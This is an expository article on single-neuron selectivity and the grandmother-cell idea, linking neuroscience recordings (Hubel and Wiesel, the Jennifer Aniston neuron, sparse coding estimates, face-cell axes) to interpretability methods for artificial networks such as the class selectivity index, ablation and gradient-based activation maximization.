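# Single-neuron selectivity and the grandmother cell in the interpretation of artificial neural networks

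## Selective neurons and the grandmother cell

A grandmother cell is a hypothetical neuron that responds to one specific and complex thing, such as the sight of a person's own grandmother, and to nothing else. The phrase began as a joke in a lecture course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology around 1969, and most neuroscientists who have used it since were describing an idea they reject. But the method behind the joke is serious. To learn what a neuron does, experimenters present many stimuli, note which one makes it fire most, and describe the neuron by that stimulus, such as an "edge cell" or a "face cell". Researchers who study artificial neural networks adopted this method, along with its measures and much of its vocabulary.

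### Tuning and selectivity

A neuron receives signals from other neurons and sends out a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, when their combined strength is high enough. An experimenter can place a fine electrode beside the cell and count its spikes per second, called its firing rate, while an animal looks at a screen. Suppose a cell in the visual cortex fires 5 times a second at a blank screen, 50 times at a vertical bar, 30 times at a bar that leans a little, and 5 times at a horizontal bar. A plot of the cell's firing rate against the bar's angle is its tuning curve. The vertical bar, which makes it fire fastest, is its preferred stimulus. The cell's selectivity is how much more strongly it responds to some stimuli than to others.

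Neuroscientists often reduce a neuron's tuning curve to its peak. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) explain in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* that a neuron's receptive field is usually the whole region of stimuli that makes it fire, but the term often refers only to the preferred stimulus. That leaves out the 30 spikes for the leaning bar. It also makes the description depend on which stimuli the experimenters tried. In 1959, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that cells in a cat's visual cortex respond best to slits of light at particular angles, but they had tested only a very small set of stimuli, and some stranger pattern might have made the same cells fire more.

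The sampling of neurons was also a problem. For decades, equipment could record only a few neurons at a time, which is partly why neuroscientists concentrated on those with clean tuning. Barrett and colleagues cite several later studies in which such cells were relatively uncommon. Neurons with muddled tuning often carried considerable information about the animal's task, especially when researchers analyzed many of them together.

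### Artificial units and the class selectivity index

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple function. The teaching page *Neuron Interpretation* gives an example with the inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A neuron with the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 gets a sum of about 0.67, and another with the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92 gets about −3.02. The function in this example is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the two neurons output 0.67 and 0. This output is called the activation, and it is the counterpart of a biological neuron's firing rate.

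Convolutional networks, a common design for image recognition, apply the same set of weights at every position in the picture. This produces a grid of activations, called a feature map, which researchers usually treat as one unit. *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (2020), for instance, averages the activation over all positions to get one number per image. This is convenient, but a strong response in one corner and a faint response everywhere can produce the same average.

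With one number per image, selectivity becomes easy to compute. Morcos, Barrett, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, borrowed a measure from systems neuroscience for networks that sort images into classes. They ran a set of test images through the network and took each unit's mean activation for every class. Write μ_max for the highest of these class means and μ_rest for the mean over all the other classes. The class selectivity index is then

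(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

A unit with a mean activation of 0.9 for dogs and 0.1 for everything else has a selectivity index of (0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1), or 0.8. A unit with the same mean for all classes scores 0, and a unit that is active for only one class scores 1. Dividing by the sum makes the index independent of scale, so means of 9 and 1 also give 0.8.

A high score does not show that a unit responds to only one class. Suppose there are ten classes and a unit averages 0.9 for dogs, 0.9 for trucks and 0 for the other eight. Its mean over the nine classes other than dogs is 0.1, so it scores 0.8, although "dog unit" would be a bad name for it. The problem gets worse with a thousand classes, where a unit that responds equally to two of them and ignores the other 998 scores about 0.998.

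A low score can also mislead, because a unit may be selective for a feature that several classes share. Suppose a unit responds only to fur, and five of the ten classes in the set are furry animals. If its mean is 0.9 for those five and 0 for the rest, μ_rest is 0.4 and the index is only about 0.38. Morcos and colleagues noted that a unit with a little information about every class gets a low index, and they did not examine selectivity for features as opposed to classes. They did repeat their analyses with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation reveals about which class an input belongs to, and got similar results.

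### From the frog's eye to the mother cells

The idea that one cell can represent one meaningful thing began with studies of the frog's retina. In 1953 the physiologist Horace Barlow described cells there as "bug detectors", and in the late 1950s Jerry Lettvin and his colleagues at MIT studied these and other complex cells in the frog. This work drew little attention at first. Charles Gross (2002) recalls in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* that the organizers of a 1959 meeting at MIT invited Barlow but not Lettvin, and that Barlow had to arrange for some participants to see the experiments in Lettvin's laboratory.

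Hubel and Wiesel meanwhile proposed a mechanism by which such cells could arise at higher levels of the visual system. Cells at each stage feed cells at the next, which respond to more specific shapes over a wider range of positions in view. In their 1965 paper, they left open how far this analysis could go, and remarked that the processing in the three cortical areas they had studied went only a short way toward explaining how people perceive everyday shapes.

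In a 1967 book, the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski proposed that the hierarchy ends in "gnostic" units, single neurons that each stand for a complete perception such as a particular face. He argued that people notice faces and small objects, not the lines and corners that drove the cells in Hubel and Wiesel's recordings. He also noted that monkeys with damage to the inferior temporal cortex, a region on the underside of the brain, lose specific visual abilities, and that some people with brain damage lose the ability to recognize faces but keep many other abilities. He therefore grouped his gnostic units into "gnostic fields", one for faces, one for places and so on, and predicted that destroying a field would cause this kind of selective loss. Gross, who reviewed the book when it was new, judges that the map was remarkably close to what later recordings and brain scans found. For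 about a decade, however, almost everyone who cited the book cited its chapters on learning.

Lettvin did not know of Konorski's proposal when he told his MIT students a tall story. Gross's text dates the telling to about 1969 and his abstract to 1967. The later date looks right because the story depends on Philip Roth's novel *Portnoy's Complaint*, which came out in 1969. In the version that Lettvin wrote down for Barlow in 1995, a great but unknown neurosurgeon in the Urals, Akakhi Akakhievitch, is convinced that specific cells contain ideas. He finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, whether alive or stuffed, upside down or in caricature. Then Portnoy, the hero of Roth's novel, staggers into his office, and Akakhievitch removes all of Portnoy's mother cells. Afterwards Portnoy remembers his father, the blintzes he loved on Thursdays and a red dress that walked around the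 house, but not who cooked the blintzes or wore the dress. Akakhievitch goes on to study grandmother cells.

The story describes quite a good ablation experiment. Ablation means removing part of a system, or cancelling its influence, and measuring what the system can no longer do. Akakhievitch records from the cells, removes them, and then asks Portnoy about his mother and her surroundings. Because Portnoy still knows his father and the food, the surgeon can conclude that the operation took away something specific and did not just damage memory in general. He does not run the control of removing 18,000 other neurons from another patient and asking the same questions.

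The tale is also inconsistent about what the cells represent. They responded to any mother, however displayed, but after the operation Portnoy can still conceive of mothers in general and has lost only the concept of his own. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, finds the same ambiguity throughout the later literature, where a grandmother cell is sometimes a cell for my grandmother and sometimes a cell for any grandmother. It was also unsettled whether the cell should respond only to sight, or also to a voice or the smell of a kitchen. Barwich argues that the term succeeded partly because this vagueness let it cover findings about selective cells, specialized brain regions and converging pathways without committing anyone to a mechanism. Barwich also quotes Hubel, who doubted that such a cell exists but admitted that he had no good alternative.

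In *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), Barlow set out five "dogmas" about how single neurons relate to what a person perceives. According to the fourth, a person perceives something when a few of the brain's many high-level neurons are active, each standing for a pattern of events about as complex as what a word symbolizes. According to the fifth, a high firing rate means high certainty that the neuron's "trigger feature" is present. Barlow did not think that one neuron could capture every aspect of a percept, so he rejected grandmother cells and wrote of "cardinal cells". He chose the name in contrast to the single "pontifical" cell, with consciousness attached to it, that the philosopher and psychologist William James had imagined in 1890, since cardinals are more numerous than popes and rank below them.

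Around 1970 Gross and his colleagues, also at MIT, reported neurons in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex that fired selectively to hands and to faces. Konorski took them as confirmation, and for some time they were the strongest evidence for grandmother cells. Gross himself is more careful, because a strict grandmother cell would respond to only one face, across changes in size, orientation and color, and most face cells do not. Even the most selective ones usually respond, more weakly, to a variety of other faces, and they differ in which aspects of a face matter to them. He also notes that there was little good evidence for monkey cells selective for fruit or tree branches, though training could make cells in the same region very specific to arbitrary objects. His explanation is that faces closely resemble one another and that monkeys need to tell faces apart more than they need to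 tell bananas apart.

### Localist, sparse and distributed coding

Gross's verdict on the face cells relies on a contrast between two extremes in how cells can represent a thing. One is the grandmother cell, an example of what theorists call localist coding. Roy (2013), in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, quotes Bowers's definition, in which a unit codes for one familiar thing and does not directly contribute to representing anything else, so an observer can interpret its output by itself. The other extreme is distributed coding, which Gross calls ensemble coding. In this scheme, one cell responds to wrinkles, another to white hair, and another to several different old women, and only the pattern over the whole group identifies grandmother.

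A localist code can use many cells to represent one thing. Gross stresses that there might be many grandmother cells for the same grandmother, all with the same response properties, in which case losing one or two might not eliminate the percept. In Lettvin's story, the surgeon had 18,000 cells to remove. The number of active cells therefore cannot show whether a brain uses a localist or an ensemble code, because either could involve 18,000 cells and they differ in whether those cells respond alike.

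Sparse coding lies between local and dense distributed coding. Only a small fraction of units respond to any one thing, and each unit may help represent several things. Barlow's cardinal cells are an early version of this idea. The later discovery of "concept cells" in human patients, which respond to one person across different photographs and often to the person's written name, revived the argument over where the brain falls in this range.

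Ten units that can each be on or off can represent ten things in a localist code, where each thing has its own unit. They can represent 45 things if each has its own pair of active units, and 1,024 in a dense code, where any pattern can represent a thing, including the one with every unit off. The dense code has trouble when two things are present at once, because their patterns combine into a third on the same ten units. The localist code avoids this problem because it switches on a separate unit for each thing.

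In the 1980s a group of psychologists and computer scientists, the connectionists, argued for distributed codes in artificial networks. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, conceded that one unit per entity is the most straightforward scheme and the easiest to understand, but they were interested in how shared patterns let a network generalize without an added mechanism. When a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, the connections from the units active for "chimpanzee" change. If the pattern for "gorilla" uses many of the same units, the network also becomes more likely to output that gorillas like onions. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike them, the changes to the connections from units shared by all apes largely cancel, and the liking for onions remains associated with the units particular to chimpanzees. A network with a separate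 chimpanzee unit doesn't generalize this way unless the designer adds a process to do it.

In a distributed scheme, each connection helps to store many patterns, so no single place holds a particular item. Hinton and colleagues warned that people who build a network by hand with one unit per concept may feel that they understand it, but if its behavior depends on the whole pattern of interactions, this understanding "can often be illusory". They accepted that brains have specialized regions. On their view, different modules handle different kinds of thing, and each module uses distributed patterns internally.

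Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, argued that the numbers in a connectionist network correspond to fine-grained features below the level of the concepts people consciously use. If so, searching for "grandmother" or "dog" in single units is looking at the wrong level. Superposition, the more recent idea that networks fit in more features than they have units by overlapping them, raises a related problem for single-unit labels. However, these arguments concern the usefulness of distributed codes and leave open which code a given network learns in training. Hinton and colleagues also acknowledged that the line between local and distributed codes is blurry, because in a localist network where activity spreads from each concept to its neighbors, thinking of a chimpanzee activates many units too.

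### Three claims inside one label

People who call a unit a face cell tend to claim that it responds to faces, that it represents nothing else, and that the system needs it to deal with faces. These three claims require different evidence, and each can be true without the one after it.

Researchers can test whether a unit responds to faces by comparing its responses to faces and to other things, but the label they give it may still be wrong. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah, who studies the insides of artificial networks, points out that a neuron active for pictures of dog heads may respond to the head, to an ear, to the way the fur parts, or to something with no intrinsic link to dogs that tends to appear alongside them.

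The claim that a unit represents faces and nothing else covers every input the unit could ever receive, so a single new picture could disprove it. Narrower labels are harder to satisfy. Most face cells would not qualify as cells for one particular face, because they also fire, more weakly, to other faces. The imaginary unit for dogs and trucks scores 0.8, yet it clearly does not represent only dogs. Experimenters who look only at the inputs that excite a unit most, or who compute an input that excites it even more, learn what causes its strongest responses but not its weaker ones. Barlow's doctrine largely skips this problem, because it treats strong firing as near-certainty that the trigger feature is present.

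Whether the system needs the unit depends on the unit's downstream effects, which recording alone cannot establish. The experimenter has to intervene, and the result can mislead in two ways. If removing the unit changes nothing, the unit may be idle, or it may have duplicates, as Gross's point about redundancy implies. If face recognition collapses, the unit may be the place that handles faces, or it may be something that everything depends on. Unplugging a television removes the newsreader, but the plug does not represent the newsreader. Akakhievitch's questions about the father and the blintzes are useful because they check whether the removal damaged anything else. A unit with no clear tuning may also matter a great deal. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, regard experiments on whether networks need their selective units as a defense against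 the "intuitive appeal" of single neurons.

### What a network allows and a brain does not

In a living brain, the claim that a neuron is needed is the hardest to test. Barrett and colleagues note that removing a specific neuron and measuring the effect is technically difficult, though optogenetics, which lets researchers switch neurons on and off with light, may change that. In an artificial network, the test takes a line or two of code. The experimenter fixes the unit's activation at zero, or at its average over many inputs, and runs the network again. If a unit normally hovers around 5 and only its small variations carry information, setting it to zero gives the next layer a value it has rarely or never received, and some of the resulting damage comes from that unfamiliar value. Using the average removes the variations but keeps the usual level.

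Olah lists other ways in which artificial networks are easier to study than brains. An experimenter can record every unit without noise on millions of inputs, collect more data later, and inspect every connection and its strength. There are also fewer neurons to study: Olah compares about 150 million in the human primary visual cortex with roughly 1,000 distinct ones in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, counting each set of shared weights once. Even with complete access, these simple networks remain hard to explain, and Barrett and colleagues take this difficulty as a warning that better recording tools alone will not explain the brain.

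The largest difference between studying biological and artificial neurons may be that experiments on an artificial neuron can be repeated. A physiologist who finds a remarkable cell soon loses it, because the probe has to come out or the patient goes home, and no other laboratory can test that cell. Anyone with a copy of InceptionV1 can check that unit 447 in layer 4c responds to cars.

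## The Jennifer Aniston neuron

The best-known candidates for grandmother cells come from people with severe epilepsy. When drugs do not control a patient's seizures, surgeons may try to remove the part of the brain where they start. If other tests do not locate that part, surgeons implant thin electrodes deep in the brain and wait seven to ten days for seizures. Meanwhile, the patient is awake and can look at pictures on a laptop. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues recorded from eight such patients for *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005). In one patient, a neuron fired for photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and almost nothing else on the screen, and "Jennifer Aniston neuron" became a nickname for the grandmother cell.

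### Screening and testing

The clinicians chose the electrode positions solely for medical reasons. All the data come from the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the brain that includes the hippocampus and is important for forming memories. Each electrode had nine microwires at its tip, eight for recording and one as a reference. A wire often picks up spikes from several neighboring neurons. The team counted spikes as a single unit if they could attribute them to one neuron, and as a multi-unit if they could not. Over 21 sessions they recorded 343 single units and 650 multi-units, so about two thirds of the 993 units were probably small groups of cells.

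The search began with a screening session, usually early in the morning, in which the patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects, including some that the team had picked after interviewing the patient. Each picture appeared six times, for one second each time, in shuffled order, and the patient pressed a key to indicate whether it showed a human face. The team then quickly worked out which pictures had excited at least one unit, because recording conditions can change within hours and they wanted to test the same cells. In a half-hour test session, the patient saw three to eight different views of each person or thing in those pictures, for a total of about 89 pictures of some 14 people or things.

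A unit counted as responding to a picture if its median number of spikes between 0.3 and 1 second after the picture appeared was at least two, and more than five standard deviations above the unit's average before pictures. In the test sessions, 132 of the 993 units responded to at least one picture. These units were very selective, each responding on average to only 2.8% of the pictures, or two or three out of 89.

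### Photographs, drawings and names

The Aniston cell was a single unit in the left hippocampus. The patient saw 87 pictures, and the cell responded to all seven that showed Aniston alone, with an average of 4.85 spikes between 0.3 and 0.6 seconds after the picture appeared. Before the pictures, it fired about once every 35 seconds. It responded little or not at all to other faces, animals and landmarks, and it did not respond to photographs of Aniston with the actor Brad Pitt.

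A cell in the right hippocampus of another patient responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her, and to pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, one of her film roles. It did not respond to other images of Catwoman. It also responded to her written name, which shares no visual features with her face. This response to both pictures and a written name later became a point of comparison for CLIP, an artificial network trained on images and text.

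In a third case, a multi-unit responded to the Sydney Opera House, to the words "Sydney Opera", and to the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the opera house. The multi-unit's responses therefore matched what the patient believed the building to be.

The team computed the area under each unit's receiver operating characteristic curve to test whether the unit responded to a person and not just to a few of the photographs. The area is the probability that a random picture of the person excites the unit more than a random other picture, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. They called a unit invariant if its area exceeded those for 99 random sets of the same number of pictures. About one in a hundred units would pass by chance, but 51 of the 132 passed. Of these, 38 responded to particular people, six to landmarks, five to animals and two to foods.

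The Aniston cell scored a perfect 1.00, but the team did not count pictures of Aniston with Pitt as pictures of Aniston. The score would have been lower if they had. Eight of the 51 invariant units responded to two different people, or to a person and an object. The strongest evidence for an abstract concept was a selective response to both a person and the person's written name. Eight of the 132 responsive units showed this, although the team presented names in only 18 of the 21 sessions.

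Four years later, in *Explicit Encoding of Multimodal Percepts by Single Neurons in the Human Brain*, Quian Quiroga, Kraskov and colleagues (2009) added names spoken by a computer voice to the pictures and written names. One hippocampal neuron fired for three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and for both her written and spoken name. According to a passage quoted in Roy's *An extension of the localist representation theory*, it also fired, less strongly, for the actress Whoopi Goldberg. Medical Xpress (2009) reported that another neuron fired for the footballer Diego Maradona, even in a picture where his face was not visible.

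The group also used themselves as stimuli and found neurons that responded to individual researchers and their names. Zimmer (2009), in *The legend of grandmother cells continues*, points out that the patients had met these people only a day or two earlier. Such responses can evidently form within a day or two, without years of exposure through films and magazines.

### How many things excite one cell

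Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not claim to have found grandmother cells. Some of their units responded to more than one person, and half an hour of pictures covers a tiny part of what a patient knows. They also thought they had found the cells too easily. If a neuron responded to just one person in the world, a team testing a few dozen neurons with a hundred pictures should almost never come across it.

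The argument can be made with numbers. Let *a* be the probability that a given picture excites a given cell. If a session has N units and S pictures of different things, the expected number of units that respond to at least one picture is

N × (1 − (1 − *a*)^S)

Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, estimated *a* from 1,425 units in 34 sessions with 11 patients. They first treated every value of *a* as equally likely, then used the observed responses to work out which were more probable. If a cell responds to one picture in 100, values near 1% become more probable, and if it responds to none, smaller values do. They combined the units within each session and averaged over sessions. The mean estimate was 0.54%, and they concluded that the true value most likely lies between 0.2% and 1%.

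Waydo and colleagues assumed that an adult recognizes 10,000 to 30,000 distinct objects, so 0.54% means that each cell responds to roughly 50 to 150 of them. The two medial temporal lobes contain about a billion neurons, of which a typical picture would excite about five million. The team considered their estimate an upper limit, because the pictures were familiar to the patients and because electrodes miss cells that stay silent. As many as 120 to 140 neurons can lie within range of a four-wire electrode in one part of the hippocampus, but experimenters typically identify only one to five.

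They also assumed that all cells have the same *a*, but their own figures suggest otherwise. For an average session of 42 units and 88 pictures, an *a* of 0.54% predicts about 16 responsive units and 17.9 pictures that excite at least one unit. They found 7.9 responsive units and 16.4 such pictures. About half the expected number of cells therefore responded to nearly the expected number of pictures, which would happen if a few cells respond often and most hardly ever do.

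Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, tested this on newer data and found that a single value of *a* fits extremely badly. In their best model of the hippocampus, 7% of cells respond to 2.6% of stimuli, and the other 93% respond to about 0.1%. By these figures, the small group produces about two thirds of all responses, so papers on responsive cells mostly describe an unusual minority.

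 The almost silent majority would still respond to 10 to 30 things each, if people recognize 10,000 to 30,000.

The table applies the formula to an average session of 42 units and 88 pictures. The fourth row uses the hippocampus figures that Magyar and Collins fitted to a different set of recordings.

| How cells represent things | Probability that a picture excites a given cell | Responsive units expected |
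|---|---|---|
| One cell per thing, among a billion cells | 1 in a billion | 0.000004 |
| Each cell stands for one of 10,000 to 30,000 things, with many copies | 1 in 30,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| All cells equally sparse, at the estimate of Waydo and colleagues | 0.54% | 16 |
| A small active group and an almost silent majority, as Magyar and Collins propose | 2.6% and 0.1% | 6 |
| Dense code, where half of all things excite each cell | 50% | 42 |

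Waydo and colleagues observed an average of 7.9 responsive units per session, and never fewer than three. That average is about two million times what one cell per person would predict, which rules that version out. The result also counts heavily against the version with many copies of each cell, which predicts no responsive units in most sessions. Familiar pictures would raise the hit rate somewhat, but they would have to raise it about twentyfold to explain the result. A dense code predicts too many responsive units.

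### The dispute over localist coding

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers nevertheless argued in 2009 that neuroscientists had dismissed grandmother cells too quickly. In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, he later restated the theory he defends, which covers only familiar things. It holds that a neuron responds most strongly to one such thing and may respond more weakly to similar ones, and that the brain identifies the thing when the neuron's firing passes a threshold. The Winfrey cell's weaker response to Goldberg is therefore consistent with the theory. Bowers also looked for such units in artificial networks he trained.

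The recording team disagreed with Bowers, and had already stated their position in the title of Quiroga, Kreiman and colleagues (2008), *Sparse but not 'grandmother-cell' coding in the medial temporal lobe*. Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010) replied to Bowers in *Measuring sparseness in the brain*. They argued that localist and distributed codes lie on one continuum, and that it makes more sense to measure how sparse a code is than to classify it as one or the other. They suggested that the brain may use distributed codes in early sensory areas and sparser ones in higher areas.

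Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, defended distributed coding and asked what counts as a single thing for a cell to represent. Bowers presumably recognized the toast he ate one morning, but he had never seen that piece before, so no cell could already have represented it. A cell for toast in general could not register the differences between pieces, which sometimes matter. If he instead has a cell for every piece he has ever eaten, then recognizing a new one draws on many cells, and the code is no longer localist. Bowers replied to a similar example about tulips that people need a cell for a particular tulip only if they can tell it from other tulips. Otherwise a general tulip cell is enough, and cells at lower levels supply the detail.

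The two sides also disagreed about the estimate of 50 to 150 things per cell. Bowers suggested that these might all be views of one person. Plaut and McClelland replied that *a* measures the share of distinct things a cell responds to, so a cell with an *a* of 0.2% could stand for a single thing only if the patient knew no more than 500 things, which they considered far too few. But Waydo and colleagues had noted that if these cells track what is recent or familiar, and the system holds only a few hundred items at a time, each cell might respond to just one or a few of them. At 185 items, one item per cell gives an *a* of 0.54%, matching the table's third row. Hit rates alone therefore cannot show whether the code is localist over a few hundred items or sparse over many more.

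Simon Thorpe, who is sympathetic to grandmother cells, accepts in *Grandmother Cells and Distributed Representations* that the hit rate seems too high for them. He suggests that the cortical areas feeding the hippocampus may contain both highly distributed and highly localist codes. He also proposes that a very selective neuron may be almost silent between its rare responses, which could preserve a memory for decades without reactivation. The Aniston cell was almost silent between responses, but sparse coding also predicts this. Collins and Jin, in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, similarly concluded that a grandmother code can be efficient if other cells carry a distributed code of the input.

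### Associations and context

A better test is what else excites a cell, and how strongly. Bowers's theory predicts one strong response and weaker ones to similar things, while a sparse code allows several equally strong responses. The neuron that responded to Luke Skywalker in the 2009 study also fired for Yoda, another Jedi from *Star Wars*, who looks nothing like him. The group's explanation, reported by Medical Xpress (2013), is that related concepts share some of their cells and that the brain stores associations through this overlap.

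Rey, De Falco and colleagues (2018), in *Encoding of long-term associations through neural unitization*, studied neurons in the human medial temporal lobe that responded to several things. In most cases the things were associated, and most of these neurons showed no difference in activity between them. This is hard to reconcile with a cell that has one preferred person and a threshold, unless the cell's preferred thing is broader than a person, such as *Star Wars*. A localist can always broaden the thing in this way, which is why Plaut and McClelland pressed the question of what counts as a thing.

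Neurons like the Jennifer Aniston neuron respond very similarly to different pictures of the same person. Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020) presented six patients with three pictures of each person and the person's written and spoken name, 30 times each. They could not determine from the neurons' firing which picture of a person had been shown. They describe this as a binary code, in contrast to the graded responses typical of the cortex.

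The Aniston cell did not respond to pictures of her with Pitt, which raises the question of whether a cell's response depends on context. Magyar and Collins note that a cell might represent a remembered episode in which the person appears, rather than the person. The experiment is also part of the context. In *Distributed representation of visual objects by single neurons in the human brain*, Valdez, Papesh and colleagues observe that the recordings with one-object cells came from patients who saw the same objects repeatedly, and they argue for a distributed code.

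Newer studies use larger sets of pictures and test for more than identity. *Characterization of the spatiotemporal representations of visual, semantic, and memorability features* (2026) reports on 1,770 neurons from the amygdala and hippocampus of 15 patients, who viewed 500 pictures of objects. Some neurons responded according to the object's category, and others according to how memorable the picture was. Researchers screening with a hundred celebrities could easily mistake a memorability neuron for a category neuron, because a neuron that responds more to memorable pictures will also respond most to one of them.

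### Face cells as coordinates

Recordings in monkeys show how a cell can look like a detector and be something else. In 2017 Le Chang and Doris Tsao at Caltech described each face as a list of 50 numbers for its shape and appearance, and recorded 205 face cells in two macaques. Fierce Electronics' *Researchers Crack the Brain's Facial-Recognition Code* reports that they showed the animals 2,000 faces. Each cell's firing rate followed the position of the face along one axis of this 50-dimensional space. As a formula, the rate is

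*r* = **c** · **f** + *c*₀

where **f** is the list of features, **c** holds the cell's weight for each feature, and *c*₀ is a constant. This is the same weighted sum that an artificial neuron computes.

Suppose there are only two features, nose width and eye size, and a cell has weights of 3 and 4 for them and fires 20 spikes per second for the average face. A face whose nose is 4 units wider than average raises the rate to 20 + 12 = 32. A face whose eyes are 3 units larger also gives 32, so the cell does not distinguish the two. If the nose is 4 units narrower and the eyes are 3 units larger, the changes cancel and the rate is 20. An experimenter with a hundred photographs might name the cell after the person who excites it most. But that person's face is only the furthest along the cell's axis among those photographed, and a more extreme face would excite the cell more. Identifying a face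 requires readings from many such cells.

Chang and Tsao presented this as evidence against cells for individual faces. Bowers objected that they had shown the monkeys unfamiliar human faces, for which no theory predicts dedicated cells. Rossion and Taubert (2017), in a commentary, rejected the claim that Chang and Tsao had deciphered the code for recognizing individual faces. The experiments in *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* (2024) included faces the monkeys knew, which addressed the gap Bowers had pointed out. The cells' responses depended on familiarity as well as identity, so tests that use only unfamiliar faces miss part of what these cells do.

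Even a cell's axis can change during a response. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, showed three macaques 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects, and computed each cell's axis separately from its responses to faces and to objects. For the first 50 to 100 milliseconds after a face appeared, the two axes agreed, and both pointed toward the region of the space where faces lie. The cells then switched in less than 20 milliseconds. In one face area, 62% of cells reversed direction along the main dimensions, and new tuning to finer facial features emerged. These cells are therefore well described as face detectors at first, but are better described as coordinates a tenth of a second later.

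### Removing and driving the cells

Plaut and McClelland distinguish between a unit's activity and the knowledge stored in its connections. Their example is a 1981 model of reading that has one unit for each word. If the modeler removes the unit for "time", the model no longer treats "time" as a word. In their view, Bowers's claim is about stored knowledge, so recordings of activity cannot establish it.

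Nobody can perform Lettvin's fictional operation on the cells for Jennifer Aniston, which would number in the millions and lie among the cells for everything else. Larger injuries provide rough evidence of what these cells do. Quian Quiroga and colleagues note that patients who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides generally still perceive images normally. They therefore suggest that the cells help turn what a person sees into lasting, more abstract memories.

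*An extension of the localist representation theory* describes the closest thing to driving the cells, a 2010 experiment by Moran Cerf and colleagues. In each patient, they found four neurons that each responded to a different image. They then showed two of the images on top of each other, each half visible, and the patient tried to bring out one of them by thinking about it. Every tenth of a second, a computer made an image more or less visible depending on how fast its neuron was firing. Patients succeeded in 596 of 864 trials, or 69%, so they could raise the firing of a particular cell by thinking of a particular person. But the picture changed because the experimenters had programmed the computer to read the cell that way, and the result does not show how the rest of the brain reads it.

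## Activation maximization, the search for a unit's preferred input

Quian Quiroga and colleagues found the Jennifer Aniston neuron because her photograph happened to be among the hundred or so pictures they tried. Without it, they would have recorded the cell as unresponsive or named it after another picture that produced a few spikes. Activation maximization replaces the fixed set of pictures with a search for an input that makes a chosen unit's activation as high as possible. Researchers in Montreal introduced it for artificial networks in 2009, and ten years later neuroscientists used versions of it on monkeys and mice.

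### Searching by hand

Physiologists usually begin with bars, shapes, faces and household objects, and keep whatever makes the cell fire. In *XDream*, Xiao and Kreiman (2020) describe this traditional search as a combination of intuition, earlier findings and luck.

In the 1990s Keiji Tanaka and his colleagues searched more systematically for the preferred inputs of cells in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex. Their reduction method starts with an object that excites the cell and simplifies it step by step, as long as the response stays high. Suppose a cell fires 40 spikes a second for a photograph of an apple and just as fast for a plain red disc with a short stalk, but only 10 when the experimenter removes the stalk and 12 when the disc is gray. The experimenter concludes that a strong response requires a red disc with a stalk. This is more precise than "apple cell", but it still depends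 on the apple, because another starting object might have led to a different shape. The starting picture may also be far from the cell's peak. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) note in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network* that when experimenters deformed effective pictures, cells often fired more for the deformed versions.

In spike-triggered averaging, the experimenter shows the animal random noise instead of chosen objects, collects the noise images that came just before each spike, and averages them. If the cell adds up its inputs with fixed weights, the average shows which parts of the image excite it and which suppress it. The method fails for a cell that fires when a spot is either much brighter or much darker than its background. Bright and dark spots come before spikes equally often, so they cancel, and the average is a uniform gray. Ponce and colleagues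 say the method has produced nothing useful in higher visual areas, where cells combine their inputs non-additively.

All these procedures test only a tiny fraction of the possible images. Ponce and colleagues calculate that a patch of 100 by 100 pixels can hold about 10^3,010 different images even if each pixel is either black or white. They showed each picture for a tenth of a second, followed by a blank of one to two tenths, so they could show at most 18,000 pictures an hour.

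### Following the gradient

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, turned the search into a calculation. Write h(x) for the activation of one unit when the network receives the input x, with all the network's weights fixed. They looked for

x_max = arg max h(x), over all x with ‖x‖ = ρ

A unit's preferred input is the input that gives the highest activation among all inputs of length ρ. The length ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. Without a fixed length, the search might never end, because making the same image more intense could keep raising the activation. The search takes five steps.

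1. Fill the image with random pixel values.
2. Compute the gradient, which gives for each pixel how fast the activation would change if that pixel became slightly brighter.
3. Change every pixel a little in the direction that its gradient indicates.
4. Rescale the image to length ρ. Erhan and colleagues used the average length of the images in the dataset.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the activation hardly increases any more.

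Training a network uses the same kind of gradient, but it changes the weights and leaves the inputs alone.

For example, suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of two inputs, with weights 3 and 4, and ρ is 1. The gradient is (3, 4) everywhere. The search starts at (1, 0), where the activation is 3, and each step adds a tenth of the gradient and rescales the result. The first step gives (1.3, 0.4), which rescaling shrinks to about (0.96, 0.29), and the activation rises to 4.04. The next two steps raise it to 4.56 and 4.80. The search converges to (0.6, 0.8), where the activation is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5.

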